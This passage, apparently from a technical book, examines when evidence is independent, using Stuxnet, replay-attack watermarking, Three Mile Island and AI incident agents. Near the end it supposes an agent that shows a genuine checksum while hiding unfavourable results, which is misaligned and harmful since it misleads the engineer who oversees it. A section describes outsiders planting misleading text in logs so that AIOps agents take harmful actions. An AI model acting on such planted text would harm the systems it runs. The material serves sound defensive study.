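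One of the people behind the early attack told the *Times* that the attackers expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. According to the Iran Times, officials told Sanger that Iran had fired people. These accounts come from the attackers' side and may flatter the operation. If they are accurate, managers who saw normal readings naturally blamed their staff.

The inspectors' counts, which were independent of the plant's control systems, showed in February 2010 that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. The counts could reveal that something had gone badly wrong, but they were reported only every three months and could not show Iran the cause. However, Albright and colleagues found that another outside measure, the plant's output of enriched uranium, rose significantly over the same months, though it remained far below what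 the centrifuges should have produced.

The pressure controllers inside the plant had small readouts of their own. If McDonald and colleagues are right that Stuxnet only replayed values, someone who walked over to a readout during the overpressure attack might have seen a high figure while the control room showed a normal one. If Langner is right about the recalibration, the readout would probably have been wrong too, and only an instrument with its own calibration would have shown the true pressure.

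If the plant used the monitoring software that Stuxnet targeted, network traffic could also have exposed the later version. An infected monitoring computer requested data from the controllers every five seconds, and no legitimate program used that data. Langner's team saw this traffic in its laboratory, and he thinks anyone who thoroughly analyzed the plant's traffic would have noticed within hours that something was wrong. But they would first have needed a reason to analyze it. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010.

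During the speed attack, people in the hall could probably have heard the centrifuges change speed. The attack ordered at least 164 of them to slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a standstill and then speed up again. Langner thinks experienced staff would have noticed if they had taken off their protective headsets. The centrifuges may have slowed less than ordered, because heavy rotors take a long time to lose speed. Albright and colleagues thought the speed might fall by less than a fifth before the attack ended. If the pitch follows the speed, that is a drop of between three and four semitones at most, which should still be audible in a steady hum.

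Stuxnet could not falsify the sound of the machines, because the sound did not pass through any controller or screen. But a technician who phoned the control room to report that the machines sounded wrong would have had only an assertion, and every recorded speed would have contradicted it. A manager who accepted only signed records would have believed the replayed readings. It would have been better to treat the call as a reason to collect new evidence without using the controller, for example by sending a second person into the hall with a handheld speed meter. A microphone in the hall with its own recorder would have given the manager a recording to check.

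## When two pieces of evidence count as two

Two pieces of evidence are independent if they would not both be wrong for the same reason. A handheld speed meter would have helped the manager at Natanz because the malware that falsified the controller's readings could not reach the meter. Agreement between two checks does not show that they are independent, because the same fault can make both wrong in the same way.

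Independence here is defined over cases in which the claim is false. Suppose one check passes a damaged replica with probability *f*₁ and another does so with probability *f*₂. If the checks are independent, both pass a damaged replica with probability *f*₁ × *f*₂. Two independent checks that each pass 2% of damaged replicas would both pass only 0.04% of them. If a single fault misleads both checks on 1% of damaged replicas, both will pass at least 25 times as many.

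### A second match from the same source

In the earlier calculation, with match rates of 99% for an intact replica and 2% for a damaged one, a checksum match raised the probability that the replica was intact from 0.70 to 0.991. Now suppose that, if the replica is damaged, there is a 10% chance that the source of the checksum is also broken or under an attacker's control, and reports a match every time. The crash might, for example, have left the checking tool connected to an undamaged backup. A damaged replica then produces a match with probability

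0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118,

and one match makes the probability that the replica is intact

(0.70 × 0.99) / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.118) = 0.6930 / 0.7284 = 0.951.

The engineer might run the check again. If ordinary errors occur independently in each run but a broken source stays broken, an intact replica matches twice with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, and a damaged one with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02² = 0.1004. The updated probability that the replica is intact is 0.6861 / (0.6861 + 0.0301) = 0.958, which is hardly higher than before.

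More runs cannot remove the 0.10. Even if an intact replica never failed a check and ordinary errors disappeared, the probability could not exceed 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.959. A new nonce for each run would not help either.

A second source with an independent 10% risk raises confidence in the replica much more. A damaged replica now passes both checks with probability 0.118² = 0.0139, so a replica that passes both is undamaged with probability 0.6861 / (0.6861 + 0.0042) = 0.994.

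Most real pairs of sources fall between these cases. Suppose each source still has a 10% risk, but half of that risk comes from something that would break both, such as one administrator's account. The shared failure then has a probability of 5%. If it does not occur, each source passes a damaged replica about 7.2% of the time, so the overall probability that both pass it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.072² = 0.055.

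| Matches received | Chance of this if the replica is damaged | Probability that the replica is intact |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11.8% | 0.951 |
| Two from the same source | 10.0% | 0.958 |
| Two from sources that share half their risk | 5.5% | 0.977 |
| Two from fully separate sources | 1.4% | 0.994 |

If the engineer switches after two matches, the chance of switching to a damaged replica is 4.2% when both matches come from one source and 0.6% when they come from separate sources.

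The engineer could get a second match by having a different program read the replica's files directly from the disk. This avoids the database software, but both checks would still compare the replica with the checksum that the primary stored at 02:00. If the primary had already lost payments by then, the replica would have copied the loss and both checks would match. The card processor's figures do not depend on that checksum, although they are less detailed and leave out customers who paid by other means.

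### Physical watermarking

When only one source is available, the operator can still test whether its readings respond to the real process. In the abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the engineer Bruno Sinopoli compared a replay attack to intruders who record security video and play it back during a break-in. A guard who suspects this can wave at the camera and see whether the wave appears on screen.

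Physical watermarking applies the same idea to a control system. The operator adds a small, secret, random signal to the commands sent to the machinery, then checks that the sensor readings respond as they should. Mo and Sinopoli proposed it in 2009, and *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, surveys the designs that followed.

These designs build on an ordinary fault detector, which uses a model of the plant to predict each reading. Let *z*ᵢ be the difference between reading *i* and its prediction, and let *W* be the normal variance of that difference. For one sensor and the last *T* readings, the detector computes

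*g* = *z*₁²/*W* + *z*₂²/*W* + … + *z*_T²/*W*

and raises an alarm if *g* exceeds a threshold. In normal operation *g* averages *T* and follows a chi-squared distribution. With *m* sensors, *W* becomes a matrix and the average becomes *mT*.

An attacker who knows nothing about the plant can defeat this detector by replaying recorded readings. The recording has the same statistical properties as genuine readings, and the detector keeps updating its predictions from the readings it receives. In some systems the predictions therefore come to match the recording, and the alarm sounds no more often during an attack than on a normal day. In others the predictions drift away from the recording, and the detector eventually catches the replay on its own.

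The watermark helps in the first kind of system. The recording contains the plant's response to the old random signal, while the predictions include the new one. This mismatch raises *g* by an average amount proportional to *Q*, the watermark's variance.

The operator pays for this with slightly worse control. Engineers often measure control performance by a cost that combines the size of the deviations from the target with the effort spent correcting them. With one control input, the watermark adds

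(*V* + *B*²*S*)*Q*

to that cost. Here *V* is the weight on control effort, *B* is how strongly the input moves the system, and *S* is the future cost of a deviation.

An invented example shows the size of the trade-off. A pressure deviation *x* changes at each step by the command *u* plus a random disturbance with variance 1, and the sensor adds noise with variance 2. The operator wants to keep the average of *x*² + 2*u*² low. For this system *V* = 2, *B* = 1 and *S* = 2, so that average is 3 without a watermark and 3 + 4*Q* with one. The detection rates below assume 100 readings and a threshold that gives false alarms 5% of the time.

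| Watermark variance *Q* | Control cost | Average of *g* per reading during a replay | Replays detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.15 | 3.6 (20% higher) | 1.08 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 6.0 (100% higher) | 1.40 | 78% |

The basic detector doesn't use the operator's knowledge of exactly which random signal went in. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) extends the approach with a detector that looks for the specific mismatch this signal would produce. In the example with the smaller watermark, such a test would raise the detection rate from 14% to about 63% without further reducing control performance.

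Liu and colleagues also describe a version that learns the plant's behavior as it runs. They simulated a system with three sensors and allowed the watermark to raise the control cost by 10%. After about 10,000 learning steps, an attacker recorded and replayed 100 readings, and the detector's statistic rose clearly. This was one run on a randomly generated system, and the survey lists tests on real systems as future work.

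#### Attackers who can predict the response

A watermark works only while the attacker cannot reproduce its effect. An attacker who reads the commands in real time and has a good model of the plant can calculate how genuine sensors would respond and send those values. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* notes that earlier designs assumed attackers would not do this. It proposes a more robust watermark against an attacker who knows the system but can read only some of the commands and sensors. Liu and colleagues also report that Rubio-Hernán and colleagues found attackers that the original schemes miss and proposed using several watermarks at once.

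Stuxnet controlled both the readings and the commands at the main controller, so a watermark generated there would have been useless. The operator would have had to add the watermark and check the response somewhere else.

Unlike a nonce, a watermark could expose a pressure controller that malware had recalibrated to treat every signal as normal, because the controller's readings would not change with the watermark. A reading that was always too low by the same amount might still escape detection, since it would rise and fall correctly.

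Another design transforms the sensor readings instead of the commands. A filter at each sensor alters the readings, and a matching filter at the controller restores them. The two filters change their settings together from time to time, so a recording made under old settings comes out distorted. This does not reduce control performance when there is no attack, but it may miss an attack even after the settings change. It also protects readings only after they reach the first filter, so it would not detect a sensor that was already wrong.

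A database can use a similar test. The primary could write a new random number to a special table every second and send a copy to a separate service. At 02:16 the engineer could read the latest number on the replica and use the service to look up when the primary wrote it. A replica that had stopped receiving changes at 01:30 could not produce the number written at 02:13. Finding that number on the replica would show that this change had arrived, but a replica can receive every random number and still lose a payment.

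### How many sensors can be wrong

With several sensors, it can be possible to recover a system's state even when an attacker controls some of them. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that this is generally impossible once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

Suppose three gauges measure the same tank, the true pressure is 100, and the operator assumes that at most one gauge is false. If the readings are 100, 100 and 140, only 100 fits. If an attacker controls two gauges, the readings may be 100, 140 and 140, which is exactly what the operator would see if the pressure were 140 and one gauge were false. The majority reading is then wrong. With four gauges, two of them false, the readings may be 100, 100, 140 and 140, with no majority.

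The exact condition also covers sensors that measure different things. Correcting *q* false sensors requires any two different states of the system to produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point during the observation period. If two states differ on only 2*q* sensors, an attacker can falsify half of them and leave readings that fit both states. With *p* sensors, *q* must therefore be less than *p*/2.

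The proof assumes that the operator has an exact linear model and noise-free readings. The attacker can make the compromised sensors report any values, but controls the same sensors throughout. Noise would make the operator's task harder because it can mask small false values.

Almost all systems reach the limit of just under half, but only in the mathematical sense of "almost all", which treats the equations as if they were picked at random. Engineers don't design plants at random. For example, a tank might have two level gauges and a flow meter on the inlet. If the meter is false, the operator can find out by watching how fast both level gauges rise. If one level gauge always reads 10 centimeters too high, the gauges disagree, and the operator can't use the meter to tell which is right because it measures only the flow. So this system has three sensors but can't always correct for one false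 sensor. A third level gauge would fix this.

Noticing a problem takes less evidence than correcting it. If two of three pressure gauges give false readings, the third reading still differs from theirs, and that may be enough for an engineer who only has to decide whether to hold back an irreversible action. But a single faulty gauge can then block a necessary action.

The limit is a number of sensors, but one intrusion may corrupt many of them. At Natanz, adding more pressure sensors behind the controllers that Stuxnet could take over would not have produced a majority of trustworthy readings.

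### Agents that repeat one source

AI agents can make one piece of evidence look like several even when there is no attacker. Ma and colleagues list this risk as "false corroboration from shared provenance". It occurs when two or more apparent confirmations come from one source, one model's output or one earlier record, and whoever combines them counts them as independent. In their example, the procurement, product and finance departments each file a favorable review that cites the same dashboard, and the approval then records that three independent departments confirmed the result.

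No department has to pressure another for this to happen. Each review may even be accurate about what the dashboard showed.

Ma and colleagues defined this risk but did not test it, so they give no estimate of how common it is. A copied claim that has lost its source and hedges looks much like a new finding, and their other results suggest that deciders often lack the information to tell them apart. In the contract-routing experiment, the reviewer's identity reached the approval stage in only 9 of 240 runs. They also had an agent audit 100 records from other multi-agent systems, which repeatedly showed a later agent turning an earlier agent's error or uncertainty into an established fact.

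In the replica example, agent R posts "the replica is intact" in the incident channel. Agent S reads the message and reports that the replica is fine. Agent T reads both and tells the engineer that two agents have confirmed it. If the engineer treats the three messages as independent claims, each with the 95% and 40% rates assumed earlier for R, the calculation becomes

(0.70 × 0.95³) / (0.70 × 0.95³ + 0.30 × 0.40³) = 0.969.

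The engineer would then think the risk of a damaged replica was about 3%, when R's word alone leaves it at about 15%.

A shared input can also mislead agents that do separate work. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooling plate for a battery. Engineering software simulates the plate by dividing its shape into small cells, called a mesh. If two simulation reports use the same faulty mesh, both can be wrong in the same way, even if different agents wrote them. Each report could have an accurate history and still add little to the other. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a report's provenance and its independence as separate requirements.

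The agents themselves may be the common cause of their agreement, as when every agent that Clark and colleagues tested on disk errors blamed the application. A second agent that runs on the same model may read different evidence, but it still has the model's blind spots.

### Comparing the wording of reports

One way to find copies is to compare their text. Epistemic Guard, Maxwell's proxy for signing receipts, also has a filter for web pages, because news sites often reprint the same agency story under different addresses. The filter splits each text into overlapping runs of words and measures what share of the distinct runs two texts have in common. It merges them into one source if, for example, they share at least 25% of their three-word runs or 55% of their four-word runs.

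Maxwell first tested 45 stories, each on three sites, and the filter reduced every set to one source. Maxwell then rewrote copies to different degrees, with 50 sets at each level.

The last column below is a rough prediction that assumes an edit replaces a fraction *r* of the words at random. A three-word run then survives with probability *s* = (1 − *r*)³, and two texts of equal length share about *s*/(2 − *s*) of their distinct runs.

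| Rewriting | Sets merged into one source | Predicted share of three-word runs in common |
|---|---|---|
| Light, about 15% | 100% | 44% |
| Intermediate, about 30% | 40% | 21% |
| Moderate, about 45%, with clauses restructured | 0% | 9% |
| Heavy, over 80% | 0% | Under 1% |

The prediction crosses the 25% threshold between light and intermediate editing, which is where the filter begins to fail. So the failures come from the method, and a different threshold would only change where they begin. A lower threshold would also merge more independent reports, since two separate checksum reports written in the same standard format might share most of their words.

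This is a serious weakness for agents' messages, because a language model that passes on a finding usually summarizes it in new words, whereas news sites often reprint agency stories nearly word for word. Without meaning to hide anything, S could reword R's message so thoroughly that the filter would count S and R as two sources.

### Tracing reports to their origin

Provenance records avoid this problem because they do not depend on wording. Each report lists the identifiers of the records it used, and each of those records lists the ones it used in turn. A program can follow these links back to the original measurements and count them.

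Suppose agent R cites receipt 81, the checksum run, agent S cites R's message, and agent T cites both messages. All the citations lead back to receipt 81, so the engineer has three descriptions of one measurement. If T had also queried the card processor, the processor's signed answer would be a second piece of evidence.

Agents may leave out sources, so the runtime should record what each agent read before it made a claim. If S had R's message in its input, the engineer can treat the two reports as connected even when S does not cite R. This is cautious, since S may have seen the message and then checked the replica properly, and the receipts should show whether it did.

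Two different receipts at the end of a trail may still come from the same source. For example, two queries to the same faulty database produce receipts with different identifiers and times, and both have valid signatures. NabaOS receipts name the tool but have no separate field for the machine that answered. A more useful record would also include the machine, the software version, the account that controls it and any reference value used in the comparison. In the cooling-plate example, the record would include the mesh.

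With these details, a program could warn the engineer that two matching checksums came from the same database server, or that both relied on the primary's value from 02:00. It could not warn about a shared cause that nobody had recorded, such as a bug in a library that two checking tools use. The company can look for such overlaps before an incident by damaging a test copy of the replica and seeing which checks still pass together.

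## Genuine records that do not support the claim

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the control system had ordered the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours, and much of the reactor's core melted.

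According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had added the light after that incident. But the light showed only whether the signal to close had been sent, so it looked the same whether or not the valve had closed. The Commission found that this contributed to the confusion.

### Genuineness, truth and support

If the control system had signed the state of the light together with a nonce from the operator, the signature would have certified that, after receiving that number, the control system reported having sent the valve a signal to close. That statement would have been genuine, current and true, but it would not have shown the valve's position, because nothing in the light's circuit measured it.

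A decider therefore has three questions to ask about a record:

- Is it genuine? It is if it comes from the stated source and nobody has altered it.
- Is what it says true?
- Does it support the claim? It does if the record, when true, makes the claim likely.

The answers can come apart in several ways.

| Record and claim | Genuine? | True? | Would it support the claim if true? |
|---|---|---|---|
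| R changes "mismatch" to "match" in a checksum report and claims that the replica's payments were correct at 02:00 | No | No | Yes |
| A recalibrated pressure controller at Natanz signs a normal figure, and an operator claims that the pressure is safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| The control system at Three Mile Island signs "signal to close sent", and an operator claims that the valve is closed | Yes | Yes | Only if the valve obeys |

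Relying on the light was reasonable on an ordinary day. In an invented example, the valve sticks open 2% of the times that the control system orders it to close, so the light is right 98% of the time. The operators then see the pressure keep falling, which always happens when the valve is stuck and happens 5% of the time when it is closed. The probability that the valve is stuck rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%. Looking at the light again cannot lower that figure, because the light looks the same whether the valve is stuck or closed. The light was useful evidence only because the valve usually closed when ordered to, and in an incident, commands often fail to produce their intended result.

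Other instruments gave better evidence, but the operators misread it. A record can support a conclusion that nobody present knows how to draw. The pipe below the valve was hot, as it would be if steam were escaping, but the valve had leaked before and the operators attributed the heat to that. The Commission also found that they had never had specific training on the dangers of saturation, the point at which the cooling water starts to boil. When the water reached saturation, they did not recognize what it meant.

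Agents have the valve light problem whenever they cite a successful command as proof of its effect. Before R switches payments to the replica, someone has to confirm that the old primary has stopped. If it has only lost its network connection, it may reconnect and accept payments while the replica does too. R might order the primary to shut down and obtain a signed receipt that the primary's power controller accepted the order. That receipt supports "I ordered the primary to shut down", but R would need something like a reading of the machine's power draw to support "the primary is off".

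### True observations and wrong diagnoses

Agents that diagnose faults also draw wrong conclusions from true observations. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing cloud systems, gives the example of an agent that tests a connection to a service but uses the wrong port, the number that identifies which program on a machine should receive a message. The connection fails, and the agent may then treat the failure as a symptom of the incident and use it to support an incorrect diagnosis. A receipt for this test would be accurate and would include the port number, but someone would have to notice that the number was wrong.

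Evidence can also be real but not unusual. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of how diagnostic agents search for causes, describes an incident in which an agent blamed an advertising service that produced errors all the time. The actual cause was a storage node of the database, and the agent never looked below the level of the services. The errors were real, but they would have appeared in the logs whatever had caused the incident, so *t* and *f* in Bayes' rule were nearly equal. Comparing the errors with those of the previous day would have shown that they were routine.

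The study traces other wrong diagnoses to agents that invent a cause to fill a gap, or that give up on a source of evidence after a query fails or returns nothing.

A diagnosis can also be right without adequate support. In one investigation from *Cloud-OpsBench*, a service was looking for programs with one label, but the programs carried a different one. The agent named the correct component and cause, but it inferred the mismatch from other signs without comparing the labels, which would have taken only one more query. The benchmark therefore gave it only partial credit for its evidence.

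### Tying a claim to its evidence

To judge whether a record supports a claim, a reader needs to know which record goes with which claim. An agent's answer may contain a dozen claims and as many citations, and another agent may rearrange them when it summarizes the answer. A citation can end up beside the wrong claim and still lead to a genuine record.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that prevents this by binding four things together:

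| Part of the receipt | In the replica example |
|---|---|
| The exact words of the claim and their position in the agent's answer | "The payments table matched at 02:00", the first sentence of R's message |
| The source passage, with its position and hash | The line of the checksum report that gives the result |
| The version of the source, and whether the agent had access to it | The report signed at 02:16, which R had permission to read |
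| The sequence of steps up to the answer | R requested the check, received the report and wrote the message |

The software computes one hash over all of these. Leaving out a fixed label at the start, the formula is

*D* = *H*(*E* ‖ *c* ‖ *a* ‖ *S* ‖ *M*),

where ‖ means that the software joins the items end to end. *E* is the hash of the ordered steps, *c* the hash of the claim's words, *a* the claim's position, *S* the hash of the source references, and *M* the hash of a list that identifies the run and the versions of its sources. To verify a receipt, a program extracts the claim from the saved answer, reads the passage again, recomputes every hash and compares the result with *D*. If someone attaches R's receipt to the sentence "The replica has every payment", *c* changes and the comparison fails.

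Hu and colleagues tested the receipts with 1,280 substitutions, 128 of each of ten kinds. They moved receipts between claims, actions, runs and versions of a source while leaving everything else valid. The verifier caught 1,275 of them (99.6%). An exact comparison of hashes should miss none, so the five misses probably come from the software or the test rather than the idea.

They also tried simpler arrangements on some of the same substitutions. The table gives the share that each arrangement caught.

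| What the agent keeps | Claim moved | Evidence moved | Receipt swapped between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citation | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% |
| A citation and a separate log | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| A citation and a log with the same run number | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| All parts bound by one hash | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% |

A citation plus a full log caught only about 18% of claims that had been moved to the wrong evidence, though many companies would regard that combination as thorough record-keeping. The log shows what the agent did and the citation shows where a passage is, but neither records which words the passage was meant to support. A shared run number helps detect a receipt from another run, but it does little when both claims come from the same run, which is the more likely mix-up during an incident.

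The method adds little overhead. A receipt takes up about 1.9 kilobytes and takes about half a millisecond to verify. However, the method relies on the program that records the agent's steps to record them truthfully, as do other receipts signed by the agent's own runtime.

### Judging support separately

This kind of receipt does not stop R from claiming too much. If R writes "The replica is intact" and cites the checksum line, the software will bind that sentence to that line. In a smaller test by Hu and colleagues, the verifier rejected all 144 receipts they had damaged, but accepted all 16 in which the claim shared enough words with its source but did not follow from it.

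The researchers therefore measured support separately, using 384 pairs of a claim and a cited passage. Two people judged each pair independently, without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. The published rates imply that the passage supported the claim in half of the pairs. The researchers then compared several automatic tests with the human judgments.

| Test of support | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
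|---|---|---|
| The receipt is valid | 93.8% | 1.0% |
| At least half of the claim's words appear in the passage | 32.3% | 11.5% |
| A language model judges the pair | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Word overlap plus checks for conflicts | 7.3% | 14.6% |

The first row shows why binding and support should be scored separately. A decider who took a valid receipt as a sign of support would have accepted 180 of the 192 unsupported claims, while the best test accepted 14. With a sample this size, the test's true false acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 12%.

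That test starts with word overlap and adds four rules. Every number, name and time in the claim must appear in the passage. The claim also fails if it contains one word from a listed pair of opposites, such as "opened" and "closed", and the passage contains the other. Adding the rules one at a time cut false acceptance from 32.3% to 24.5%, 16.7%, 11.5% and then 7.3%. The rules take little compute, and anyone can see why a claim failed.

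These wording checks would not have caught the mistake at Three Mile Island. They would pass the claim "the valve is closed" against the record "a signal was sent to close the valve". Two of the claim's four words, "the" and "valve", appear in the record, which just meets the threshold. The claim contains no number, name or time, and the record does not contain "opened", the opposite of "closed". The record doesn't support the claim because valves sometimes stick, and comparing the wording cannot reveal that. The list of opposites also includes pairs like "red" and "blue" or "arrived" and "departed", so it seems better suited to general text than to server logs.

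A language model might account for sticking valves, but models judge support poorly in other ways. The EvidenceNet verifiers, for example, accepted every altered dossier. Checking a binding is exact, so anyone who repeats it should get the same answer, whereas judging support has a known error rate. A company may also want to replace the judge later without reissuing its receipts.

The two failures also call for different responses. If the binding fails, the engineer should find out how the records got mixed up and fetch the right one. If support fails, the record may still be good evidence for a narrower claim, and R can either make that claim or collect more evidence.

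### GSAR and the kinds of evidence behind a claim

An incident report usually mixes observations with inferences, and the two can sound equally certain. "The database server's processor was at 95% at 02:10" might come from a monitoring tool, while "this caused the payment failures" might be the model's inference. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a system developed at Oracle that makes this difference explicit.

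A language model acting as judge splits the report into single claims and gives each one two labels. The first is the kind of evidence behind the claim. There are eight kinds, including a direct match with a tool's output, a field in an alert, a search that found nothing, an inference, and general knowledge of the field. The second is one of four verdicts:

- Grounded: the evidence supports the claim.
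- Ungrounded: the evidence does not support it.
- Contradicted: the evidence conflicts with it.
- Complementary: the claim offers another valid view that conflicts with nothing else, such as a second possible contributor to a slowdown.

Each kind of evidence has a weight between 0 and 1, with tool output at or near 1 and inference lower. The system adds up the weights of the claims under each verdict and computes the score

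*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*),

where *G*, *U*, *X* and *K* are the totals for grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, and *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for contradictions. Kamelhar used *ρ* = 0.5. A score of 0.80 or more lets the report through. From 0.65 up to 0.80, an agent rewrites the summary from the same evidence, and below 0.65 the agents go back and investigate again. The middle option saves money when the evidence is good and only the wording goes too far.

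The labels are more useful than the score to whoever has to decide. Suppose R's report contains two grounded tool results, each with a weight of 1, and one ungrounded inference, "the replica has every payment", with an invented weight of 0.6. The score is 2 / 2.6 = 0.77, which is low enough that an agent rewrites the summary. If R adds a third tool result that is true but irrelevant, such as how full the replica's disk is, the score rises to 3 / 3.6 = 0.83. That is high enough for the report to go through, even though the claim the engineer's decision depends on still has no support.

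Contradicting a claim can even raise the score. If the card processor's figures contradict the inference in the first version of the report, the score rises from 0.77 to 2 / 2.3 = 0.87, because a contradicted claim counts only half as much against the report as an ungrounded one. Including *ρ* in the formula does keep contradictions from disappearing without a penalty, as intended. But since *ρ* cannot exceed 1, evidence against a claim can never lower the score more than a lack of evidence for it. For a decision that is hard to reverse, a single contradicted claim about the main point should block approval regardless of the score.

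Kamelhar tested GSAR on short factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, not on incidents. In one test, a model wrote summaries that deliberately went beyond the evidence, and four models took turns judging 200 claims. The judges put only 22% to 31% of the refuted claims in the contradicted class. Some of the others went into the ungrounded class, which also lowers the score, but an engineer who reads only the list of contradictions would miss most of the refuted claims.

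A separate language model also graded 50 of these overreaching summaries. Its grades did not rise with GSAR's scores and may have fallen (a correlation of −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.02). On single claims the correlation was +0.53. This was partly because one judge often marked statements like "the passages do not mention this" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained invented claims. GSAR therefore seems least reliable on the kind of report it was meant to catch, though the grading model could also be wrong.

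Kamelhar acknowledges another weakness in labeling evidence by kind. Tool output carries the most weight, so anyone who can influence what a tool returns can greatly influence the score.

### Misleading text in genuine logs

Outsiders can often influence what a log contains, because logs record what people send to a system as well as what the system does. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, found that outsiders can get misleading text into the genuine logs of a running system. The text offers a plausible but incorrect explanation of an error, and the AI agents operating the system may believe it and take actions that harm the system.

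This can happen without anyone forging or altering a record. The logging program accurately records what it received, and a signature would correctly certify that it did. The log entry is evidence that someone sent the text, but the agent errs by treating the text as the system's own account of its condition. Ghosh's rule for agents' reports about themselves should also apply to a stranger's words: signing them does not make them independent evidence.

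Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defense that cleans operational data before an agent reads it. Because most of this data has a regular structure and text from users plays only a small part in diagnosis, the system can remove or neutralize that text with little loss. In their experiments, it reliably blocked the attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance.

This result is promising because the filter does not rely on the agent to recognize a lie. The filter may work less well when a user's input really caused the incident, for example when an unusual character in a customer's name crashes the payments program. Keeping the unaltered log and marking which of its fields outsiders can write to would let an engineer read the original text in such cases without exposing the agent to it.

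### What the decider should ask to see

Most of these errors come from a gap between what someone measured and what someone else concluded. The engineer can see the gap by asking R for the measured quantity, the inference and the alternatives R has ruled out.

| Claim | Measured quantity | Inference | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relief valve is closed | A signal to close | The valve obeyed | The valve stuck; check the temperature of the pipe below it |
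| The advertising service caused the outage | Errors in that service | The errors are new | The errors occur every day; compare them with yesterday's |
| The replica has every payment up to 02:13 | A matching hash for 02:00, and log entries up to 02:13 | The replica received and applied every later change | Some changes never arrived; compare the totals with the card processor's |

R should state exactly what the instrument measured. "The hash of the payments table as of 02:00 equals the stored value" is better than "the integrity check passed" because it lets the engineer see that the check does not cover the last fourteen minutes. The inference should then list what else has to be true for the claim to follow.

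An alternative counts as ruled out only if R can point to a record that would have looked different if the alternative were true. If the worry is that payments from 02:10 are missing, the card processor's total is such a record, but a second checksum for 02:00 is not.

Some evidence suggests that asking for this improves the diagnosis as well as the report. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic system that keeps a running record of its evidence, competing explanations, unresolved conflicts and next checks. On 66 real incidents, it scored higher than a matched version without this record, both for its final answers and for the process that led to them. It also finished slightly fewer cases, because it more often left a case open when the evidence had not settled it. In the replica example, R might likewise report that the payments up to 02:00 are intact and that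 it cannot yet tell whether the rest are.

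## Evidence that is never shown

R could also keep quiet about the payments it is unsure of. Suppose it runs three checks on the replica:

- The checksum of the payments table for 02:00 matches the primary's.
- A scan of the replica's log finds a gap at 02:09.
- The card processor has 31 more payments on record than the replica does.

R sends the engineer only the signed checksum report, with the sentence "The payments table matched at 02:00." The report is genuine and recent, and it supports the sentence. It still misleads the engineer, because R chose which of the three results to show.

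Economists call it verifiable disclosure when a sender can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Signatures and receipts move an agent from cheap talk, where its claims cannot be verified, toward verifiable disclosure. The theory therefore describes how an agent that cannot forge evidence can still mislead by withholding it.

### Silence as the worst case

The basic result comes from two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both are about a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to a buyer.

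To apply the argument to R, let *q* be the probability that the switch is safe, given R's evidence, and suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The engineer knows that R has evidence, and R's objective favors getting authority. If the engineer assumed *q* was 0.5 whenever R showed no evidence, R would show any evidence that put *q* above 0.5 and withhold the rest. *q* would then average 0.25 across the withheld evidence, so the engineer should lower the estimate to 0.25. R would now do better to show any evidence that put *q* above 0.25, which would lower the average for the rest to 0.125. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until R gains nothing by withholding any evidence except the very worst.

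The engineer can skip these rounds by assuming the worst about anything R fails to show, provided R knows that the engineer will do so.

People often don't make that assumption. In the laboratory experiments of Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders tended to withhold unfavorable information, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. If an engineer always treats silence as 0.5, R can hide the worse half of its evidence, and the engineer's estimate is then twice what it should be.

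### When there may be nothing to show

Unraveling also fails if the agent might have no evidence. Ronald Dye showed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) for company managers who may or may not have learned something about their firm's value. Investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon extended the model in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) and showed that managers hide less bad news as investors become surer that the managers are informed.

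Let *h* be the probability that R has evidence. If R has none, it cannot prove that. R shows evidence above some cutoff *t* and withholds anything below it. At the cutoff, showing the evidence and staying silent must lead the engineer to the same estimate, so the estimate after silence equals *t*.

Silence can arise in two ways. With probability 1 − *h*, R has nothing, and the chance that the switch is safe averages 1/2. With probability *ht*, R has evidence below the cutoff, which averages *t*/2. The estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

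*t* = [(1 − *h*)/2 + *ht*²/2] / [(1 − *h*) + *ht*].

Multiplying out gives *ht*² + 2(1 − *h*)*t* − (1 − *h*) = 0. If *s* is the square root of 1 − *h*, the positive solution is

*t* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

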